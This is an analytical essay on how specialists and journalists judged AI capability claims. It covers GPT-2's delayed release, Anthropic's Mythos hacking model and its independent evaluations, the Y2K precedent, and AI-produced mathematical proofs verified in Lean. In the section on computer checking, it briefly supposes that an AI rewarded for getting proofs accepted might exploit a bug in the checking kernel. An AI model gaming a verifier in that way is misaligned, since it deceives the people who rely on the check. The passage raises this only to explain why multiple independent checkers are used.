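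Specialists in language processing were mostly scornful. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) listed their complaints the next day, including that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify the results. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

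OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell University survey of how believable people found the model's writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version scored 6.72.

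OpenAI reported the lack of misuse on the day it released the full model, so the finding covered only the months when the public had smaller versions. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know of every threat. The finding therefore does not show that the fear was unfounded. The survey is better evidence against the last stage of the delay, because anyone with the August version could already produce text that was almost as convincing.

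OpenAI was probably too worried about GPT-2 itself, but many of the specialists who called it nothing special paid too little attention to what would follow. OpenAI had predicted that the same method would keep improving with more data and computing power, and it led to GPT-3 and then to ChatGPT.

Seven years later, GPT-2 was the obvious comparison for Mythos. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since 2019. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said Anthropic's approach closely resembled OpenAI's early strategy. It added that the launch had "elements of a publicity stunt" but that the caution might be justified.

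### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Its members included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic promised them up to $100 million worth of free use.

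Anthropic also announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, about 99 percent of which had not yet been fixed. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so readers had to take most of this claim on trust. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that the company had not reported how many of the flaws had been confirmed.

Parts of the system card were less dramatic. Anthropic judged that "catastrophic risks remain low" and explained in a footnote that its safety policy had not required it to restrict the model. It also wrote that it was working on models for general use and the safeguards they would need, so a careful reader in April would have known that it hoped to sell similar models later.

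### Alarm and doubt in April

The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign". He wrote that if Mythos became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system. The heads of America's largest banks met the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to discuss the model, and the Bank of England stepped up its testing of AI risks.

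People at security companies were among the most alarmed. In The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*, an executive at Palo Alto Networks predicted "some sort of catastrophic attack" connected to AI agents within the year. Alex Stamos, who worked at a security startup, agreed that the threat was real but mocked Anthropic's "marketing schtick" of illustrating terrifying products with cute cartoons.

University experts sounded calmer than firms that sell protection. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Scientific American that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors considered Mythos "pretty much more of the same". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. Both suspected that incentives explained some of the alarm. Security firms gain from fear, and Martin said that organisations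 rarely lose money by predicting calamity. A few quotations selected by journalists cannot show how common this bias was, but the difference between sellers and professors is what one would expect if it existed.

The reaction of David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, was more informative because part of it went against his earlier criticism. He again complained about the company's "history of scare tactics", but he also said the world had no choice but to take the threat seriously.

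Gary Marcus initially expressed some concern, arguing in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI could do harm without being generally intelligent. He then argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested an attack with an important protection switched off, that freely available models could already do some of the same work, and that Mythos seemed only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that "we were played", but he still thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical defences.

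Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that little had changed. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 serious flaws. On one well-known security test, Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent, which Newport considered solid progress but hardly a nightmarish leap. He also cited two reports that small, cheap models could recognise the flaws Anthropic had highlighted.

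A reader replied that the two reports described the same experiment, by the security startup AISLE, and quoted AISLE's caveat that it had shown the small models the faulty code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to search entire programs. Recognising a flaw that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Newport, who had warned his readers against trusting companies' claims without independent checks, had not checked AISLE's claim carefully enough.

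Much of this argument was about whether Mythos was a sudden leap, which is a different question from whether it was dangerous. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Mythos roughly followed the existing trend once he allowed for its larger size, but still thought it had crossed a threshold at which AI hacking became "quite scary". Steady progress can eventually produce a dangerous model, so Swire's colleagues could be right that Mythos was what they had expected even if banks had good reason to prepare for it.

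### What independent tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of its expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

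The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Martin compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against good defences. Journalists gave different but fair descriptions of this result. Tom Quinn wrote that the "jury is still out" on Anthropic's claim of a fundamental threat, while Scientific American reported that the danger seemed real but more limited than the company had implied.

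In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates two abilities that Anthropic's announcement had presented together. An attacker needs both to find a flaw in software and to build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of that flaw.

The evidence of a jump in exploit ability was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Some people had understandably seen no difference between the two models. Epoch AI explained that some early results came from an unfinished version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and that several older tests had become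 too easy to separate the best models.

Newport's comparison had the second problem, because the test could not show a large gain over Opus 4.6. Epoch AI uses a higher score of 74 percent for Opus 4.6 on that test, which makes the improvement about nine percentage points, even smaller than Newport thought. But it also estimates that at least 5 percent of the problems are impossible to solve as described, so the best possible score is at most 95 percent. Opus 4.6 fell about 21 points short of that maximum and Mythos about 12, so failures on solvable problems fell by more than 40 percent.

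Marcus's point about disabled protections was only partly right, because one of the tests on which Mythos improved most kept the standard protections on. However, a model could pass that test without escaping the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so the test does not show that Mythos could take over a normally protected machine.

The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos was as good as elite human researchers. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found only one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no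 evidence that it worked better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI suspected that Mythos's main advantage in searching was raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

The early sceptics were therefore wrong about exploits, but they had a good case that the ability to find flaws was not new. Anthropic's most quotable claim, that Mythos had found thousands of flaws, was the weakest evidence of a leap. In May, Anthropic's own researchers wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that they had been most concerned by Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

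### A similar model goes on sale

On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it used the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 differed in its safeguards, which passed requests for help with certain risky tasks in computer security, biology or chemistry to a less capable model. It cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

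Marcus felt vindicated, and in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* he reminded readers that the world had not ended and complained that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door". He wrote that the company's valuation had risen after the April scare and that the trick was an old one, which he summed up as "Scare, hype, release". Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, were among those who wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement.

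The release is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on better safeguards. An honest company and a cynical one could both have released Fable 5 in June. Marcus would have had a much stronger case if Anthropic had sold the unrestricted model to everyone. His argument about the company's incentives was stronger, because the people who decided that the safeguards were good enough also stood to profit from the sale. Anthropic told Axios that it had used internal and external testers, but the public could not easily judge how hard those testers had tried to break the safeguards.

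Two months without a catastrophe was also weak evidence about the danger of a model that few people could use. More evidence came in October, when *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described a serious flaw in PHP, software that runs a large share of the world's websites. Researchers had found it with an OpenAI model, so Anthropic was not the only company whose models could do such work. By 13 November, the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to repair the flaws Mythos had found.

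Between 12 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft's email, Apple's online services, several large companies and the National Security Agency, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the United States. Social media filled with talk of a coordinated attack. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that all the affected organisations denied this, and that in most cases an upgrade or a repair had gone wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reported both the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth's warning of worse to come and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's assurance that the country was "not under systemic attack".

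These events support the prediction that AI would find flaws faster than anyone could fix them. They don't confirm Friedman's fear that criminals would shut down infrastructure at will, because hurried repairs seem to have done more visible damage that week than hackers did. Attacks were also increasing, though the evidence for this was patchier. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, describes one man who spent a weekend taking calls from companies under attack and found that the specialist firms he rang for help were fully booked.

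### Does a motive to exaggerate make a warning false?

Few critics spell out the marketing argument in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic gains if people believe that its models are extremely powerful.
2. It would therefore call Mythos dangerous whether or not this was true.
3. So Mythos is not especially dangerous.

The first premise is mostly right. A reputation for power attracts customers and investors, and delaying a release costs little while the model remains ahead of its competitors, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out. Anthropic still gave up some revenue by waiting. Fear of its products could also lead to stricter laws, though Sacks and others believed the company wanted those.

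The second premise is plausible for only some of Anthropic's statements. Nobody could disprove its statement that the consequences "could be severe". But the company also claimed that Mythos could break into widely used software, and it gave the model to Google, Microsoft and the British government, which could test this. Curl's maintainer published his disappointing result, so Anthropic did risk public contradiction. A company that expected such checks would be less likely to invent an ability than to describe a real one in excited language.

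The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. If a company would announce a claim whether or not it was true, the announcement does not change how likely the claim is, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed. In April 2026 the claim was not unlikely to begin with, because AI models had been getting better at hacking for years. Newport meant his examples of earlier models to be reassuring, but they gave people more reason to expect the next model to be dangerous.

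GPT-2 is weak evidence that developers call models dangerous even when they are not. Many false warnings would make that a reasonable assumption, but GPT-2 was a single case. It came from a different company than Mythos, although some of the same people were involved, and OpenAI had openly doubted its own decision. The case justifies some suspicion of the next warning, but it is not evidence of what Mythos could do.

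The argument does support checking companies' claims. Newport recommends that people "almost entirely discount" claims by AI companies until someone independent has verified them. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe, but it works less well for deciding what to do. A bank that thinks a warning is only 20 percent likely to be true should still repair its software at once if a break-in would cost a hundred times as much as the repairs. Similarly, the bankers who met the Federal Reserve did not have to trust Anthropic to think the meeting was worthwhile.

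The sceptics also relied on an interested party. They cited an experiment by AISLE, a security startup that benefits if customers think they can manage without Mythos. The British government's test and Epoch AI's review did more to settle the dispute than speculation about anyone's motives could.

### Criti-hype

Critics can also spread a company's message for free. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for this. For example, if an advertisement claims that an app can read your emotions, a critic who warns that this will destroy privacy has repeated the claim without asking whether the app works. Vice published an interview with Vinsel about the idea, with a title suggesting that big technology companies want people to think AI will kill everyone.

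Friedman's column fits this description. He treated Anthropic's account of Mythos as fact, added that superintelligent AI was arriving early in this area, and discussed the consequences for world politics. He said very little about whether the company was right. By contrast, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, which also called for urgent government action, cited independent tests alongside Anthropic's own. A warning based on such tests may still be good publicity for the company, but its author has not simply assumed that the model is as powerful as advertised.

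The term "criti-hype" describes how a criticism works as publicity, not whether it is true. Friedman may have helped Anthropic find customers and also been right to worry. Dismissing every warning as criti-hype is much the same mistake as inferring from Anthropic's motives that Mythos is harmless. Someone who dismissed every warning would also have missed the real improvement in building exploits.

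Another of Vinsel's complaints applies whether or not the warnings are accurate. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he criticises scholars who say they care about injustice but study fashionable new technologies that hardly anyone uses yet, while neglecting existing harms. GPT-2 was a good example of such a technology in February 2019, but Mythos was a less clear one because the flaws it found were already in software that hospitals and banks used every day.

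### The year 2000 bug

When Marcus pointed out in June that the world had not ended, he was inferring from the absence of disaster that there had never been much danger. People often make the same inference about the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits to save space, so they would treat 2000 as 1900 and might calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. In the late 1990s people feared power cuts, grounded aircraft and vanished bank accounts, and the world spent $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs, by a rough estimate. There were few serious failures on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

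The software engineer Martyn Thomas disagrees in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), which lists faults that engineers found in advance by setting clocks forward. In these tests, a Swedish nuclear plant's computers shut down the reactor, and the security system at a Chrysler factory stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Some faults remained after the repairs. A hospital computer system in England miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Thomas had run Deloitte's international Y2K services, so he has an interest in defending the work, but he concedes that consultants and equipment sellers exaggerated the threat.

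The quiet New Year's Day of 2000 was weak evidence that the Y2K bug had never been dangerous, because people had taken precautions. The more effective the precautions, the less anyone can learn when nothing goes wrong. Suppose someone in 1999 thought there was a 50 percent chance that the bug would cause disasters if nobody acted, and that the repairs had a 90 percent chance of preventing them. After a quiet night, she should lower her 50 percent estimate only to about 47 percent. If nobody had repaired anything, and a real danger would have left just a 10 percent chance of a quiet night, she should lower it to about 9 percent.

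The best evidence therefore comes from places where people took few precautions. The economist John Quiggin was one of a few sceptics who predicted that little would go wrong even there. In *Y2K*, he recalls that governments advised travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, which had supposedly done too little, and that many small businesses and schools had done almost nothing. Most of them had no serious trouble. He argues that fixing problems as they appeared would have been enough for most organisations.

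This is much stronger evidence than the quiet night alone, but the comparison is imperfect. The Conversation points out that software companies distributed their repairs worldwide, so those who had not prepared benefited from work that others had paid for. Newsday adds that many other countries depended less on computers than the United States did. Quiggin notes that hardly anyone has published serious research on whether the spending was worthwhile, and doubts that the argument will ever end. The evidence suggests that the bug was a real danger to some important systems, that the predictions of general collapse were wrong, and that some organisations spent far too much on equipment that did not need a date.

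Anthropic restricted access to Mythos between April and June while its partners repaired their software, so two months without a disaster were likely whether or not the warning was justified. GPT-5.5 is closer to a case without precautions, since OpenAI released it and no cyber catastrophe followed. But it was weaker than Mythos at building exploits, and OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to people it had vetted. Tests by the AI Security Institute and others are more direct evidence, because they show what a system does without anyone having to wait for a disaster.

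People who defend precautions can misuse the Y2K story too. Nothing can count against a warning if a disaster proves it was right and the absence of one proves the precautions worked. Anyone who issues a warning can avoid this by predicting what will happen to people who ignore it. Precautions can also do damage. On New Year's Eve 1999, a faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Hurried software repairs appear to have caused some of the outages of November 2026 in a similar way.

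## Mathematicians and AI proofs, from a withdrawn claim to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can check a proof as many times as they like, whereas nobody can rerun 1 January 2000 without the Y2K repairs. A proof is correct if each step follows from the ones before it, regardless of who wrote it or what they stood to gain. That makes mathematics the best test of how specialists receive capability announcements, because anyone can later compare their first reactions with an answer that hardly anybody disputes. Mathematicians also have a reason to doubt these announcements too much, because AI may take over work that they love and earn their living from.

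### Ten problems that people had already solved

Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

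Sellke's wording was literally true, but Weil's was not. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed.

By Marcus's account, mathematicians and AI researchers objected within hours, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher whose own post had drawn 100,000 views, began to backtrack the next day. Weil deleted his post. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". His criticism should carry less weight because he runs a competing laboratory, but anyone could check Bloom's claim by looking up the papers.

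Physicists needed much longer to deal with cold fusion. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Other laboratories had to piece together the details, build the apparatus and wait for results, and a few reported success before withdrawing it. Meanwhile, Utah's legislature voted $5 million for the research. Most physicists had given up on the claim by early May, nearly six weeks after the press conference. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake by going public before specialists had checked their claim, but Bloom could check it by reading. More of value also remained afterwards, because the solutions GPT-5 had found were real and finding forgotten papers is useful. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, thought at the time that AI was most valuable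 for jobs like this.

Some commentators read too much into the blunder. In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", but a misleading post about a literature search is weak evidence of what the next model will be able to do. Olson also wrote that GPT-5 had passed off answers from the internet as its own, but OpenAI's staff, not the model, had misdescribed the answers.

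The damage to OpenAI's reputation lasted, at least for a while. When the company announced a real result seven months later, a news story was headlined *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), followed by "for real this time".

### From a disproof to 722 papers

By January 2026, individual users were getting new solutions to math problems from ordinary chatbots. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* quotes a TechCrunch report about Neel Somani, a software engineer who pasted an open problem into ChatGPT, came back 15 minutes later to a full solution, and confirmed it with proof-checking software.

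The result that OpenAI announced in May was much bigger. Suppose many points are placed on a flat sheet, and we count the pairs that are exactly one centimetre apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this count can grow only slightly faster than the number of points, as it does when the points form a suitable square grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. This time the company showed the disproof to outside mathematicians, including Bloom, before announcing it, and published their remarks with it. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal (the most prestigious prize in mathematics), called it "a milestone in AI mathematics", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

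This is how source discounting should work. OpenAI's word alone had very little credibility by then, so it relied on statements from people who had no reason to flatter it, including a man who had publicly embarrassed it in October.

In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It concerned whether the equations can break down for a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Awan (2026) reported in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours. They built on earlier human research, however, and a dispute followed over how much of the discovery belonged to the AI. By 9 October, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) listed "Navier–Stokes forced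 blowup", a breakdown under an outside force, among theorems that computers had checked down to the rules of logic.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, in the announcement that drew 15.2 million views and Marcus's complaint about cheerleaders. The blog Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' first reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results "was complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions deeply creative. These mathematicians chose to write in, so they are not a representative sample of the profession, but their reactions show that some people with good reason to resent the results praised them within two days.

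### What a computer check guarantees

Many of the 2026 proofs came with code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Ordinary proofs skip steps that an expert can fill in, but a Lean proof must make every definition and step explicit. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows logically from the axioms of mathematics. If the kernel works properly, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms, but it may not mean what its readers think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version that simply says "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

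Nobody could prove the careless version in Lean, because it is false. A more likely problem is a correct proof of something easier than the advertised theorem. Buzzard counted about 290 results in the October release that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than that, but someone who heard only that the paper "came with Lean code" would have thought Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture. This is also why published counts of how much of the release had been checked in Lean differ. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of the results in *On mass-produced math*, while the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 put the share with Lean code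 at about 60 percent in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026).

The kernel could also contain a bug. Buzzard mentions one that Lean's developers had to explain in August 2026, and an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find and exploit another. So mathematicians now run important proofs through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

Lean specialists were strict about verification even when they were friendly. Buzzard had been working on his own Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic finished one first, and in Xena's *FLT* (2026) he congratulated the company. But when Anthropic first showed him its 13 million lines of code, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could not vouch for anything until he saw the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

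The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much harder to judge. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the prime numbers never stray far from their expected frequency. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page letter in which he wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". The letter came with 17 million lines of Lean.

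Sutherland (2026) kept a public table of checks that same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By the evening, all 175,187 modules had compiled, and two independently written kernels had accepted the full proof. Sutherland, who works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. The checks did not rely on Claude's opinion, because other people wrote the programs that accepted the proof, and dozens of others compiled the code themselves.

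The following afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that number theorists had vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, so he could not have proved an easier theorem under the same name. Two of the checkers that accepted the proof have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false one. Yates (2026) pointed out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to verify an important proof.

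### Calling a checked proof a claim

"Claim" was the right word on the day of the announcement. The next day, the Guardian reported that "experts say the claim checks out", a line quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Other writers kept using the word after the check. On 30 November, Pagel (2026) wrote in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that two more of the Clay Institute's prize problems "have been claimed solved" this year, although she opened the post by saying that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. On 4 December, Forshaw's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) used "proof" in the headline and an employee's "claim to have solved" the problem in the line beneath it. An undated essay by De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*,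 puts "proof" in quotation marks.

Pagel and Forshaw probably did not mean to cast doubt. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to pay, and journalists write "claim" by habit, with good reason. In June 1993 the *New York Times* celebrated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on its front page, and a gap then turned up that took about a year to close. But a reader who sees only the line under a headline cannot tell habit from doubt, and by December there was no reason left for caution. The Chinese article on the October release had a better rule, which was to treat a result without Lean code as merely "claimed", so that readers could learn something about the evidence from the word.

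Three examples are far too few to show that the press systematically doubted AI proofs, and one of them is a personal blog.

### Wrong, unreadable, uninstructive or stolen

The philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede write that many in the mathematical community are "deeply unhappy" with the AI results. Mathematicians were making at least four complaints, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another. Their unhappiness therefore doesn't by itself show that the results are shaky, though someone who hears about it might well conclude that they are.

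Once the Riemann proof had been checked, hardly any specialists said it was wrong. That criticism was more reasonable for the October papers without Lean code. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of those papers and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard still counted three retractions, all caused by one sign error.

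The complaint that nobody can read the Riemann proof was true when the proof came out. Its 17 million lines would fill about 250,000 printed pages, which would take just under 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge wrote in his letter that he expected others to simplify it massively. Avigad, Buzzard and other Lean specialists have a more general version of this worry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they welcome AI's help but fear that a rush to put everything into Lean will do lasting damage if people do it badly.

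A proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping mathematicians understand why. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them now hold without that assumption, even for someone who has not read the proof. An explanation was still missing on 21 November, when the Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Stepanov had used for a related problem, and says that Claude found a way to imitate a step that seemed to have no equivalent for whole numbers. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in the October papers could do all sorts of new things with them, and he thought this was a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

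The quarrel over credit was the angriest. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists against the conduct of AI companies. The declaration grants that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, so the signatories did not doubt the capability. In October a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson reports that people widely mocked this sentence, and he imagined G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had asked *him* for all those identities. Credit for the Riemann proof is awkward in a different way. Alpöge says he set the direction and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and his timeline of the work starts with a result announced on 6 October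 by OpenAI, his employer's rival. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, said that the rules for the million-dollar prize "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

Disputes over credit have no bearing on whether the theorems are true. If anything, people who fight over credit for a proof must think the proof is valuable. In the Erdős episode of 2025, the solutions were correct, readable and instructive, and the only error was the claim about who had found them.

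### Does a proof have to be understood?

De Toffoli and Duede raise a more fundamental objection than complaints about manners. For most of history, they argue, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but other mathematicians can follow them, so in principle anyone can check a proof without taking another person's word for it. A machine can check a formal proof without understanding anything. If mathematicians accept such proofs without following them, they may gain certainty but lose the understanding they wanted from proofs.

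Critics of AI sometimes raise the bar once a system has cleared it, and this could be an instance, since the argument that checking is not enough comes just as machines have become better at producing proofs that pass. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as the gold standard, and that the flood of AI proofs might lead them to "articulate a new ideal for mathematical proofs". The introduction above the essay, probably written by an editor, advertises a "radical new definition". In June 2026, the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* was still praising Lean for sparing mathematicians the ups and downs of checking and rechecking their work.

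But the demand for understanding is much older than the AI proofs. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), written seven months before the Riemann proof, opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." De Toffoli argued in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021) for a notion of proof tailored to human beings. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer work through a huge number of cases, some mathematicians and philosophers complained in almost the same terms.

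What happened to the four-colour theorem seems to me the most useful evidence, because the complaint and the acceptance existed side by side.

Mathematicians still wanted a proof they could understand, but they continued to call the result a theorem in textbooks. The same is true of the classification of finite simple groups, which people proved by hand over more than ten thousand journal pages that hardly anyone has read in full. Mathematicians have long wanted proofs to give them understanding, but they have seldom refused to call a theorem proved because its proof didn't. De Toffoli and Duede can therefore defend "empty triumph" as a judgement about what is valuable. Their quotation marks around "proof" are harder to defend, unless they would also use quotation marks for some famous human proofs.

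Their point about taking another person's word is also weaker than it looks. Someone who runs an independent checker on the Riemann proof relies on software and hardware rather than on Alpöge or Anthropic, much as an astronomer relies on a telescope.

### Moving the bar, in both directions

People have complained about shifting standards for AI since at least the 1970s, when the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In mathematics, standards have changed quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models for failing to multiply reliably, and that in mid-2025 the big news was a gold medal in a competition for schoolchildren.

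Raising a standard is not always biased. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but they learned otherwise from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Their old test was a bad one, so dropping it was reasonable. It helps to ask whether the critic named the test in advance, and whether she applies the new one to people as well. The Riemann hypothesis was named in advance. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on the dangers of AI, wrote that one could reasonably wonder whether AI had been solving famous problems that happened to suit it. He thought that excuse no longer held, because people had named this problem beforehand more often than any other.

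Enthusiasts lower the standard for a solved problem just as easily. Weil counted finding an existing solution in the literature as solving the problem. The October release supposedly solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, but Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63 percent of the 372, or about 234. This reduces the success rate from about 9 percent to about 6 percent.

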